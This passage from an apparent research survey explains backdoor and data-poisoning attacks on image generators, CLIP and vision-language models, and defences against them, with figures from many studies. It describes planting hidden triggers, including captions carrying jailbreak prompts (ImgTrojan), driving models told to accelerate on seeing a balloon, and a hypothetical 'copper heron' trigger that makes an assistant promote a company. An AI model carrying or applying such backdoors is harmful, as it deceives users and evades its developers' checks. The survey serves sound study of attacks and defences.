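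BadT2I fine-tunes the denoiser, guided by a clean copy. It is much better at adding content than replacing it. It succeeded 99.6% of the time when the payload was a small picture in the corner and 91.3% when it was a black-and-white style, compared with 40.3% for the cat. Lin and colleagues suggest that a payload is easier to plant if it doesn't conflict with the prompt. EvilEdit needs no training examples because it directly edits the weights that connect words with image regions. Its trigger in this test was "beautiful dog", a phrase many users would type without meaning to trigger the backdoor.

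These rates also depend on the judge. A conventional image classifier found a cat in only 37.1% of EvilEdit's pictures and 24.8% of BadT2I's.

Personalisation teaches a model a new subject, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. Textual inversion does this by adding one word to the model's vocabulary, and DreamBooth by fine-tuning the denoiser. The attacker supplies the wrong photographs, here six pictures of cats for a new kind of "dog". A personalised word is easy to share because it is a small file that leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Textual inversion also did less damage to the model's output for clean prompts, with 84.3% of details drawn correctly, compared with 70.9% after DreamBooth.

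*VillanDiffusion* showed that captions can contain a trigger even if the attacker doesn't modify the text encoder. In Lin and colleagues' test, the phrase "latte coffee" made the model reproduce the target picture almost exactly, but the attack took 29 hours and required poisoning all the training data.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 was harder to backdoor than version 1.5. BadT2I's success rate with the cat fell from 40.3% to 8.3%, and DreamBooth's fell from 51.3% to 4.4%, although Rickrolling still succeeded 83.7% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's more varied training data.

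### Poisoned pictures and captions alone

Most of these attackers alter the model or its training procedure, but Pan and colleagues changed only the data. They pasted a patch onto pictures from nine of the ten classes in a small dataset and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". They then trained Stable Diffusion in the usual way, with a poison rate of 10%.

When the model was then prompted for a garbage truck, 54% of its pictures showed something else with the patch, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the patch, and only 26.1% were normal. No genuine garbage truck in the training data had carried the patch, so the model had spread it to a kind of picture the attacker had not altered.

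Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. The increase is smaller than the gap between the 10% poison rate and 73.4% suggests. If the ten classes are about equal in size, roughly half the training pictures with the garbage-truck caption already carried the patch.

At poison rates below about 5%, most generated pictures with the patch still match the prompt, but at higher rates most show the wrong object. A developer can therefore clean data for a classifier by having a lightly poisoned generator redraw the dataset. The patch survives in some of the new pictures, but those pictures now mostly match their labels.

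At a 1% poison rate, a classifier trained on the original data gave the attacker's label to 87.1% of triggered images. Training on the generator's pictures instead cut that share to 0.7%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 96.9%. The defense was weaker at a 5% poison rate, where 55.6% of triggered images still got the attacker's label. On a second dataset with a different patch, the share fell only from 83.0% to 47.7%, even at a 1% poison rate.

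Amplification also makes poisoning easier to detect. Three existing detectors separated poisoned from clean pictures better in the generator's output than in its training data, although some of the gains were negligible. The developer can learn this way that the dataset contains poison, but not which pictures to remove. Pan and colleagues also found that adding poison to pictures that were duplicated in the dataset made the model copy its training data more closely and draw more wrong objects.

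When Lin and colleagues repeated the attack with longer and more realistic captions, it succeeded only 34.1% of the time. This rate is hard to interpret because their poisoned model had largely lost the ability to follow captions, drawing just 19.5% of the requested details correctly even on clean prompts.

### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for owners of images to deter companies from scraping them without permission. The owners would post poisoned pictures online to make a model draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat for "dog". The poison has to outweigh only the clean pictures of its own subject, and most subjects make up a small share of a large dataset. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of nouns each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures.

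Simply mislabelling training pictures can poison a diffusion model. Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a million pictures, with about 2,260 clean pictures related to each target. Adding 500 pictures with the wrong caption led human judges to reject 82% of the generated pictures, and adding 1,000 led them to reject 98%. But a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the mislabelled examples, with 10% false alarms.

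Nightshade hides the mismatch. It starts from a real photograph $x$ of a dog with a suitable caption, generates a typical picture of a cat, $x_{\text{cat}}$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the dog photograph:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_{\text{cat}})\big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with a visible change of at most } 0.07$$

$F$ is the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers, and the limit is on a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people. A person still sees a dog, but the model trains on something close to a picture of a cat, paired with a caption about a dog. The cats are all typical, so the poisoned pictures push the model in the same direction, whereas the effects of the varied clean pictures partly cancel out.

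The table shows results for Stable Diffusion XL after an update on 100,000 clean pictures plus the poison. Success means a classifier didn't recognise the requested subject, which also happens less than 8% of the time with clean models. Distance measures how differently the model's text encoder represents two words.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Words tested | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
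|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Above 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Replacing "dog" with "puppy" or "husky" in the prompt therefore doesn't help the user much. The attack also works across models. Poisoning with 200 pictures made using one model produced wrong results at least 72% of the time in each of the other three models tested. After 500 poisoned pictures had corrupted an older version of Stable Diffusion, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time even when the model was trained on another 200,000 clean pictures.

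The attack needs few poisoned pictures because the update is small. Only about 0.1% of the pictures in a web dataset have "dog" in their captions, so an update of 100,000 pictures would contain around a hundred of them, about as many as the poisoned pictures. When Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed was about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the subject. The pretrained models had learned each subject from 986,000 related pictures on average. If the same proportion holds, poisoning that first stage of training would take about 20,000 pictures for one word. By contrast, the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model depends very little on the amount of clean data.

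Attacks on many words at once damage the whole model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, the model's pictures for other prompts also got worse. By one standard measure, they matched their prompts less well than pictures from a much older kind of generator. The attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside the 100,000 clean ones, a far larger share than in the attacks on single words.

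Several obvious defences against Nightshade failed. Checking captions against pictures and removing the examples with the highest loss each caught 47% of the poisoned pictures, with a 10% false alarm rate. The loss filter missed 159 of 300 poisoned pictures, more than enough for the attack to succeed. Replacing the captions with automatically generated ones lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning model still described a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog.

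A later tool, LightShed, detects the added pattern itself. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed trains a network to reconstruct only the alteration to a picture. If the reconstruction is similar enough to a protective pattern, LightShed subtracts it from the picture. This works well on patterns like Nightshade's because they are more regular than real images.

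General-purpose image editors may clean protected pictures better than specialised tools such as LightShed. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), people compared protected pictures that different tools had cleaned. In 87% to 100% of the pairs, a significant majority thought GPT-4o's version showed the intended subject better than the version from LightShed or another specialised tool. LightShed also failed to remove Mist, a pattern meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style. Shan and colleagues point out that a developer would have to apply any such tool to millions or billions of pictures, and running a large image model on each would be expensive.

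### Logos without a trigger

Norvane could also advertise through an image generator. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) edited a company's logo onto objects in existing pictures, where it looked natural, and left the captions unchanged. If a logo recurs in enough training pictures and no caption mentions it, the model learns to add it to whatever it generates. The attacker uploads the pictures as a high-quality dataset and waits for users to fine-tune their models on it.

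Jang and colleagues used a detector to look for the logo in new pictures whose prompts didn't mention it. The detector found it in 45.0% of them when every training picture contained the logo, 25.6% when half did, and 10.5% when a quarter did. As with Nightshade, clean examples dilute poison that has no trigger.

A trigger made the attack far more efficient. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the data made it appear in 48.5% of the images generated for backpack prompts. The attack also worked on FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture, but the rate was only 23.9% with all the training images poisoned.

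Human reviewers and GPT-4o rarely noticed the pictures edited to include a logo when they checked them one at a time. GPT-4o found the logo when it was given several pictures together and asked about repeated patterns. The attack can spread if nobody checks, because models trained on the first model's pictures also learned to add the logo.

### Recovering a trigger from the noise

Defenders can exploit the same shift that makes BadDiffusion work. Elijah, the defence first presented at BUGS, searches for a pattern that, when added to the starting noise, keeps shifting the model's output from one step to the next. It uses the pattern to check the model for a backdoor, then retrains the model to reduce the shift. TERD, from 2024, estimates the trigger, refines the estimate and measures how far a model or an input departs from normal. When Lin and colleagues tested TERD against BadDiffusion,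 TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, it flagged all the triggered noise and none of the clean noise.

Such a perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose the trigger $r$ is a patch of ten by ten pixels that raises all three colour values by 0.5. A defender who knows $r$ can multiply each noise value by the corresponding value of $r$ and add up the results. The average sums for clean and triggered noise then lie

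$$\lVert r \rVert = 0.5 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 8.7$$

standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one input in 100,000. The difficult part is recovering the trigger from the model.

A fainter trigger is harder to spot, but the model also has to recognise it in the noise, which limits how faint the attacker can make it. InviBackdoor, an attack designed to use almost invisible triggers, reproduced its target less accurately than the other three noise attacks in the benchmark. Elijah had no effect on InviBackdoor, and Lin and colleagues didn't test TERD against it.

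Elijah's repair did much worse than TERD's detection. It raised the error of the payload by 0.34 for BadDiffusion, enough to spoil the attack, but by only 0.04 for TrojDiff and 0.13 for VillanDiffusion. Simply switching to the DDIM sampler also raised BadDiffusion's error by 0.34.

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a single formula can describe these attacks. The framework can help attackers as well as defenders. None of this helps with triggers in the prompt, because they leave the starting noise unchanged.

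### Checking prompts and attention

The simplest defence for prompts is to change the text before it reaches the model. A method from 2024 replaces words with synonyms, translates the prompt into Spanish, swaps look-alike characters for ordinary letters or makes random spelling changes. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this reduced the success rate of the textual-inversion attack from 88.7% to 40.0% and that of EvilEdit from 61.1% to 45.0%. But the success rate of Rickrolling rose from 96.8% to 100%, and that of BadT2I from 40.3% to 83.3%. UFID, also from 2024, is a more general detector of triggered inputs, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

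Rewording works by changing a fixed trigger string, so it would probably do little against a trigger defined by meaning. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explores such triggers.

T2IShield detects triggered prompts using the denoiser's attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that each word of the prompt influences. Normally "dog" and "sofa" have different maps, but a trigger can make all the maps look alike, because a single word then controls the entire picture. When T2IShield detects this similarity, it finds the word responsible and edits the model so that the word has no more effect than an empty string.

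This assumes that the payload overrides the rest of the prompt. Lin and colleagues found that the maps for different words merged under VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture, but stayed distinct under EvilEdit. An attacker who changes only one object can therefore avoid producing this signal. They suggest checking each word against its own map instead, since a backdoored model may link the word "dog" to a region that contains a cat.

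T2IShield's repair looks even less promising in the benchmark. It cut the success of all five dog-to-cat attacks to zero, but also cut the share of correct details for clean prompts to zero. Either the method itself or the benchmark's version of it breaks the model. Against VillanDiffusion's caption trigger, it raised the payload's error by 0.16 and made ordinary pictures noticeably worse.

Two defences from 2025 make the model unlearn its triggers, one through its attention maps and the other by training it to imitate another model. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) detects and removes backdoors by checking whether the model's noise estimates are consistent over time. Its test cases include BadT2I, EvilEdit, VillanDiffusion and a DreamBooth attack, a much wider range than Elijah's.

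### Clipping the image at each step

A user can also try to block the payload during generation without finding the trigger. Chou and colleagues discovered by accident that it helps to clip the image to the permitted range, from −1 to 1, at every step. The poisoned noising formula suggests why. From each noise estimate, the program can work out what clean picture the estimate implies. For a poisoned blend, the result is approximately

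$$x + \frac{(1-\sqrt{a})^2}{2\sqrt{a}}\; r$$

When $a = 0.25$, this is the target plus a quarter of the trigger image. Near the start of generation, when $a = 0.0001$, it is the target plus 49 times the trigger image, which is far outside the permitted range. Clipping removes most of that excess, which disrupts the path from the trigger to the target. Without a trigger there is little to clip, so ordinary pictures stayed about as good as before.

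Chou and colleagues warned that better attacks might get around clipping, and their *VillanDiffusion* soon showed that it was less effective with other models and samplers. They also tried pruning, which removes suspicious neurons, but it failed when they raised the learning rate slightly.

### Newer models and video

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX each use several text encoders, so altering only one may give an attacker less influence over the image. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3's three text encoders. It distinguishes attacks that replace the whole prompt, one object, the style, or the action between two figures, because each may require changes to different encoders.

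Video gives attackers more opportunities than still images do. *BadVideo* (2025), which described itself as the first backdoor attack on text-to-video models, notes that videos contain much more redundant information. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks models that generate driving scenes for self-driving cars. *BadAction* (2026) targets interactive generators, which produce a video while the user steers it. It puts the trigger in the user's control actions, so a defence that inspects only the prompt would miss it. Lin and colleagues' benchmark doesn't yet cover video.

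## How are vision-language models backdoored and defended?

A vision-language model takes pictures as input along with text. Some only measure how well a picture and a text match. The best known of these is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers use it to search for pictures, classify them and filter datasets. Other vision-language models, such as the open models LLaVA and BLIP-2, answer questions about pictures in writing. These usually contain an image encoder taken from a matching model, so a backdoor in CLIP can end up in systems whose developers never saw the poisoned data.

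### How mismatched captions bind a patch to a concept

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a vector of length one, and the inner product of two vectors measures how well the inputs match. In a batch of $N$ captioned pictures, let $u_j$ be the vector of picture $j$ and $v_j$ the vector of its caption. Training minimises the contrastive loss

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_j\cdot v_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k\cdot v_j/\tau}}\right]$$

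The first term rewards the model when a picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second rewards it when a caption is closer to its own picture than to the other pictures. The model also learns the number $\tau$, which controls how much small differences in similarity matter. In zero-shot classification, a user compares a picture with texts such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest text.

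The loss treats any caption paired with a picture as correct. Suppose an attacker puts the same small patch on a few hundred unrelated photographs and gives them captions about bananas. The photographs share only the patch, so the model can lower its loss by moving any picture with the patch towards the banana captions.

The model could also lower the loss by moving the captions' representations towards those of the pictures, which wouldn't help the attacker. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) addresses this by using many different captions that mention the target, because changing how the model represents all of them is harder than changing how it represents the patch.

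With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, or 0.01%, the patch produced the attacker's label about 50% of the time. Making the model misclassify one particular picture took even fewer poisoned pairs. Three among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Earlier classifier attacks that left the labels correct had to poison about 1% of the data.

Carlini and Terzis also found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the dataset, four years before Souly and colleagues found the same for language models. The effect of 300 poisoned pairs stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The effect of 75 poisoned pairs held until the dataset reached 1 million pairs and then weakened. Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million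 sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

Later attacks needed fewer examples. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, reached an ASR of 95.3% with 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million. Two differences from earlier work probably helped. Their captions had the same form as the texts used for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a banana", and they trained for 64 passes through the data instead of 30.

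### How the image encoder passes on a backdoor

In an answering model, an image encoder $F$ turns the picture $x$ into vectors, an adaptor $P$ converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model $G$ writes an answer to the question $q$:

$$\text{answer} = G\big(P(F(x)),\, q\big)$$

An attacker who controls the encoder can train it to represent any picture with the trigger $t$ like a chosen target picture $x^{*}$. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) gives the usual objective for such attacks, which for an image encoder is to minimise

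$$1 - \cos\big(F(x \oplus t),\, F_0(x^{*})\big)$$

plus a term that keeps clean inputs normal. $F_0$ is the original encoder. If the two representations are nearly the same, the answers will be too, whatever adaptor and language model the developer adds. Developers often freeze the encoder while they train the rest, so nothing in that training can repair it. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, BadVision, which makes an answering model describe the attacker's target instead of the picture in front of it.

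Poisoned captions give the attacker less control. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, the patch made the encoder's vectors for different pictures much more similar, but not identical. Their average similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output was sometimes unaffected by the patch, even though the patch fooled zero-shot classification with the same encoder.

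Retraining the encoder can disable the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues trained a poisoned encoder on 50,000 clean, labelled images, and the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to zero. With 5,000 images it also fell to zero, but accuracy on clean images was only 12.4%, below the 19.1% the model achieved without any labelled training. An attacker can prepare for retraining, as in *Poison-then-Hide*.

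### Cleaning CLIP

CleanCLIP is a way to repair a poisoned model with clean captioned pictures and no labels. It adds a second, self-supervised loss, which compares each picture with an altered copy of itself and each caption with a reworded copy:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{self}}$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are usually equal. The second loss teaches the model about pictures without using captions, whereas the backdoor is a false link between a picture's contents and a caption. Bansal and colleagues tested each loss separately on a model trained on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and used 100,000 pairs to clean it.

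| Cleaning | ASR | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Contrastive loss only | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Self-supervised loss only | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both | 10.5% | 18.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images left the backdoor intact because those images never contained the patch. The self-supervised loss removed the backdoor but also erased some of what the model had learned about captions. Combining the two removed most of the backdoor with little harm to the model's performance. On OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs and then poisoned, the combination reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 94.6% to 17%.

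The amount and source of the clean data matter. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the ASR for the patch was still 53%. With 100,000 pairs from a different dataset, the ASR was 29.3% and accuracy fell to 15.0%.

In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, the study presented at BUGS, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) reported a more serious limitation. Many developers now also use a self-supervised loss in pretraining because it makes the model more accurate. The team poisoned models trained with and without this loss and searched many learning rates for the most accurate model that CleanCLIP could produce with an ASR of 5% or less. The table shows the accuracy lost as a share of the accuracy before cleaning.

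| Poisoned model | Contrastive pretraining | Contrastive and self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on 3 million pairs | None | 17% |
| Trained from scratch on 6 million pairs | None | 45% |
| Same 6 million pairs, transformer as image encoder | 30% | 41% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned by fine-tuning | 17% | 33% |

A likely explanation is that minimising the same two losses again does little to remove a backdoor the model learned while minimising them. Bansal and colleagues had already found that using both losses while training on poisoned data still left an ASR of 90.7% for the patch. But this can't be the full explanation, because cleaning also substantially reduced the performance of two of the models without self-supervised pretraining.

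A defender also has to decide when to stop cleaning, without knowing the trigger. Verma and colleagues found that a model trained with the contrastive loss alone could safely be cleaned for as long as the budget allowed. With the stronger pretraining, the best model appeared partway through, and further cleaning could lower accuracy and bring the backdoor back.

Other defences act during pretraining, so they can't help someone who downloads a finished model. RoCLIP, introduced in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, breaks up poisoned pairs by matching pictures with other captions. SafeCLIP sorts the pairs into safe and risky sets and applies the contrastive loss only to the safe set. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) object in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that matching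 by overall similarity ignores details and may create new wrong pairs. They propose comparing finer features of the picture and the caption.

Poisoned training data is harder to filter for vision-language models than for classifiers. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) points out that many older methods need class labels, which captioned pictures don't have. Bansal and colleagues adapted one older method to CLIP. It found 64.7% of the poisoned pairs with a visible patch, but only 3 of 1,500 when the attacker had put the patch on real pictures of bananas and left the captions unchanged.

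More recent work again deals with models that have already been trained. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2026) removes backdoors from CLIP with a different form of fine-tuning. *Assimilation Matters* tries to detect a backdoor in CLIP's text encoder without access to the training data, by testing whether the trigger's effect can be reconstructed from the model.

### Pictures that carry another concept's features

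*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) poisons the fine-tuning data of answering models much as Nightshade poisons image generators, with pictures that look normal and have accurate captions. Suppose Norvane wants a model to describe photographs of its leaking washing machines as machines in perfect order. It takes a photograph of a machine in good condition, has a language model write a caption that stresses that condition, and changes each colour value by at most 3% of its range so that the encoder represents the picture like one of a leaking machine.

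A person who checks the altered picture sees an undamaged machine and a matching caption, but the model learns to associate the features of a leaking machine with praise. The customer's photograph needs no alteration because the leaking machine it shows is the trigger.

The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pairs plus a small number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned pairs, the model misidentified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in more than 60% of new photographs, and with 50, in more than 95%. A second attack aimed to make the model mistake a car's engine warning light for the low-fuel light, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pairs.

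In two other tasks, which aimed at persuasion, the poisoned models described junk food as nutritious and video games as good for physical health, and human raters found the answers coherent. The video game result is weaker than it sounds, because the unpoisoned model already gave similar answers for half the pictures.

The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker used a different model's encoder to make the pictures. Compressing the training pictures as JPEG files stopped it on only one of the four tasks. But Xu and colleagues used a clean dataset of 3,500 pairs, while LLaVA-1.5's training used over a million. In a dataset that large, correctly captioned photographs of Trump would compete with the poison, so 50 poisoned pairs may not be enough.

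They did not test any filters. Comparing captions with images may work better than their description suggests, because the encoder's representation of a poisoned image doesn't match the caption, even when the pair looks right to a person. A check of this kind caught about half of Nightshade's poisoned samples.

### One picture as the trigger

In *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the trigger is a specific, unaltered picture. The attacker replaces its caption with a jailbreak prompt, which is text that causes a model to ignore its safety training. After fine-tuning, the model outputs this prompt when someone asks it to describe the picture. The attacker then asks a harmful question in the same conversation.

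The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 9,198 captioned images, using two jailbreak prompts in separate experiments. One prompt asks the model to play its own opposite, and the other asks it to answer as a fictional character.

| Poisoned pictures | ASR, opposite role | ASR, fictional character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| 92 | 83.5% | 28.1% |

A model fine-tuned on clean captions complied 8.8% of the time. A single poisoned picture can therefore be enough for the attack to work, but only with the right prompt. (Tao and colleagues give the poison rate for 92 pictures as 0.01%, but it is 1%.) The attack's success rates are somewhat inflated, because the team kept only harmful questions that the model had answered under at least one other attack.

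The two-step conversation accounts for much of the effect. When the attacker asked the harmful question straight away, the attack success rate with 92 poisoned pictures was 20.3% for the first prompt and 0.4% for the second. The picture mostly gets the jailbreak prompt into the conversation without the attacker typing it, so a filter that checks only the user's text misses the prompt. A filter that also checked the model's replies could find it.

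Tao and colleagues report that 78% of the poisoned pairs would pass a common filter that drops pairs CLIP scores as a poor match. However, they ran this check on captions that put the jailbreak prompt before the picture's real description. That version of the attack is much weaker, with an ASR of 17.1% when they trained a model on such captions, compared with 83.5% in the headline result.

Their test of further training also gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples cut the ASR for the first prompt from 83.5% to 20.3%, close to the 21.6% for LLaVA before poisoning. But the ASR for the second prompt rose from 28.1% to 39.6%. The team suggests that the extra training made the model more willing to converse and so less likely to refuse.

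### A patch that adds text to the answer

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, less than 0.8% of the picture, as the trigger. When the patch is present, the backdoored model still describes the picture correctly but inserts the attacker's text, such as a web address, into the description. In a shopping assistant, a small mark on a product photograph could cause the model to add a link to Norvane's site to an otherwise accurate answer.

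The attack success rate was between 95.6% and 99.7% across three models, five datasets and three inserted texts. The attacker must be able to change the training loss as well as the data. The method adds a term to the usual loss on each token, and this term is lower when the vector predicted for the next token is closer to the correct token's vector. The added term is meant to stop the inserted text from spoiling the rest of the sentence.

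Without the added loss, the ASR in the captioning tests was still at least 96.1%, and a standard measure of caption quality fell by only 2% to 5%. A plain patch attack in the style of *BadNets* also reached an ASR of 98.0% on one of the datasets, though with worse captions. An attacker who can only poison data can therefore do most of the harm, provided they can supply enough of it. Even Lyu and colleagues found that text quality fell slightly when they poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10% or more.

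Several later attacks remove limitations of earlier ones. VLOOD, described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), doesn't require the original training data. *FreqDoor* (2026) hides the trigger in the picture's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up, so there is no patch to find. *Phantasia* (2026) adapts the payload to the context, because a repeated fixed sentence is easy to notice. The survey by Li and colleagues also describes two other attacks. One is triggered by a contradiction between the picture and the text, such as the wrong colour for an object. The other needs one trigger in the picture and a second in the question.

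### Adversarial images

An adversarial image can produce similar results without any poisoning. The attacker searches for small pixel changes that make a clean model misbehave. Li and colleagues list adversarial images that make a model write an attacker's text, leak a conversation or produce needlessly long answers. The attack doesn't alter the model itself, so the model answers normally when shown the next image.

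Poisoning and adversarial attacks can be confused because they use overlapping tools. *Shadowcast* finds its pixel changes with the same kind of search as an adversarial attack but puts them in the training data, so the trained model misreads unaltered photographs. AnyDoor is known as a "test-time backdoor" because a phrase in the question sets off the payload, but it adds a pattern to the user's picture and leaves the model unchanged, so it is an adversarial attack by the definition used here. Giving a suspicious picture to a clean copy of the same model would distinguish an adversarial image from a backdoor trigger, since only the adversarial image should still work.

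Xu and colleagues argue that poisoning is a greater danger to ordinary users than adversarial images are, because these users have no reason to upload an adversarial image but may well upload an everyday photograph. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, poisoning also succeeded more often than a published adversarial image, which worked 20.0% of the time, slightly less often than asking LLaVA the harmful questions directly.

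### Objects as triggers for cars and robots

A digital patch requires access to the image file. An attacker who wants to affect a car or a robot needs a trigger that still works when a camera captures it at different sizes and angles and in different lighting.

BadVLMDriver attacks vision-language models that make driving decisions. Its trigger is an everyday object, such as a red balloon, which makes the model give a dangerous instruction, such as to accelerate suddenly. The attacker creates the training examples by editing the object into pictures of traffic. The experiments tested the model's responses to pictures of road scenes, so they do not show that a moving car would follow the instruction. BadVLA attacks vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction into a robot's movements. Its main tests were in simulation, where the researchers control the lighting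 and the position of every object.

Results for CLIP suggest what such a trigger requires. Carlini and Terzis found that a patch of 2 by 2 pixels was too small to work in a picture 224 pixels wide, while one of 4 by 4 pixels began to. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view produces a picture of that width, a balloon 30 centimetres across at distance $d$ metres covers about

$$\frac{224 \times 0.3}{2d\tan 30^\circ} \approx \frac{58}{d}\ \text{pixels}$$

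It reaches four pixels at about 15 metres, a distance a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers in roughly one second. A sharper camera would extend the range.

A physical object's position also varies from picture to picture. When Carlini and Terzis placed the patch at random positions during training, 75 poisoned examples had almost no effect. With more than about 300, random placement worked better than a fixed position, and the patch worked anywhere in the picture. An attacker who uses an object may therefore need more poisoned examples than one who uses a digital patch. An everyday object, such as a red balloon, will also set off the backdoor by accident when it appears in ordinary pictures.

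### Defences for answering models

Defences for answering models arrived later than those for CLIP. As recently as April 2026, *Phantasia* called them "notably underexplored". One of the few methods for cleaning their fine-tuning data is BYE, which Li and colleagues describe as a filter based on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture influences the answer. If part $i$ has weight $a_i$ and the weights add up to one, their entropy is

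$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 parts. If all of them receive equal attention, the entropy $H$ is $\ln 576 \approx 6.4$. If a patch draws all the attention to four parts equally, $H$ is only $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. BYE removes training examples with unusually low entropy and needs neither a clean dataset for comparison nor knowledge of the trigger.

This defence should work best against a trigger that occupies a small area and dominates the answer. *Shadowcast* spreads its changes over the whole picture, *ImgTrojan* uses an entire ordinary photograph, and *FreqDoor* has no patch either, so none of them has an obvious spot where attention would concentrate. Even a patch may not dominate the answer. When Lyu and colleagues examined a backdoored model, one of the adaptor's outputs covered an area including the trigger, while others still focused on the plates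 of food the question was about. T2IShield, the attention-based defence for image generators, has a similar weakness.

Other methods work on the trained model or its input. PurMM uses attention to remove triggers while the model is running. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) removes the directions in the model's internal representation that the backdoor has taken over. The location of those directions may depend on the attack. Lyu and colleagues planted their backdoor by training only the adaptor. When Tao and colleagues trained only the corresponding part of LLaVA, the attack success rate was 22.3%, compared with 65.2% when they trained four middle layers of the language model. A defender who repairs one component could therefore miss a backdoor in another.

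## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a finished language model?

A company that builds its shopping assistant on a downloaded model usually has no access to the data it was trained on. If someone has taught the model to recommend Norvane after the phrase "copper heron", the company can examine only the model itself.

How a defender can search for a backdoor depends on its access to the model and what else it knows. A defender with the model's parameters can observe the internal computation on any input. If another firm runs the model, the defender sees only the answers and perhaps the probability of each token. It may also have a clean model of the same family for comparison, and it may know which behaviour it fears, such as biased recommendations or stolen passwords. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, argue that a realistic defender has the parameters and knows the feared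 behaviour, but has no training data, no clean reference model and no certainty that a backdoor exists. Many published detectors rely on more access or information than this.

### Searching for the trigger

The obvious way to look for a backdoor is trigger recovery, a search for text that makes the model misbehave whatever request it accompanies. The search is large, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers. In an image, a program can adjust each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the payload more likely, but no token lies halfway between "copper" and "silver", so for text the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements to try. The trigger must also work on many different prompts, and each token of the payload is another condition it must meet.

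The search is harder still if the defender doesn't know the payload. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and payload have a loss of 0.1.

If a search finds text that makes a model answer harmful requests, that text may be an ordinary jailbreak rather than a backdoor trigger. Some strings have the same effect on models that nobody has tampered with.

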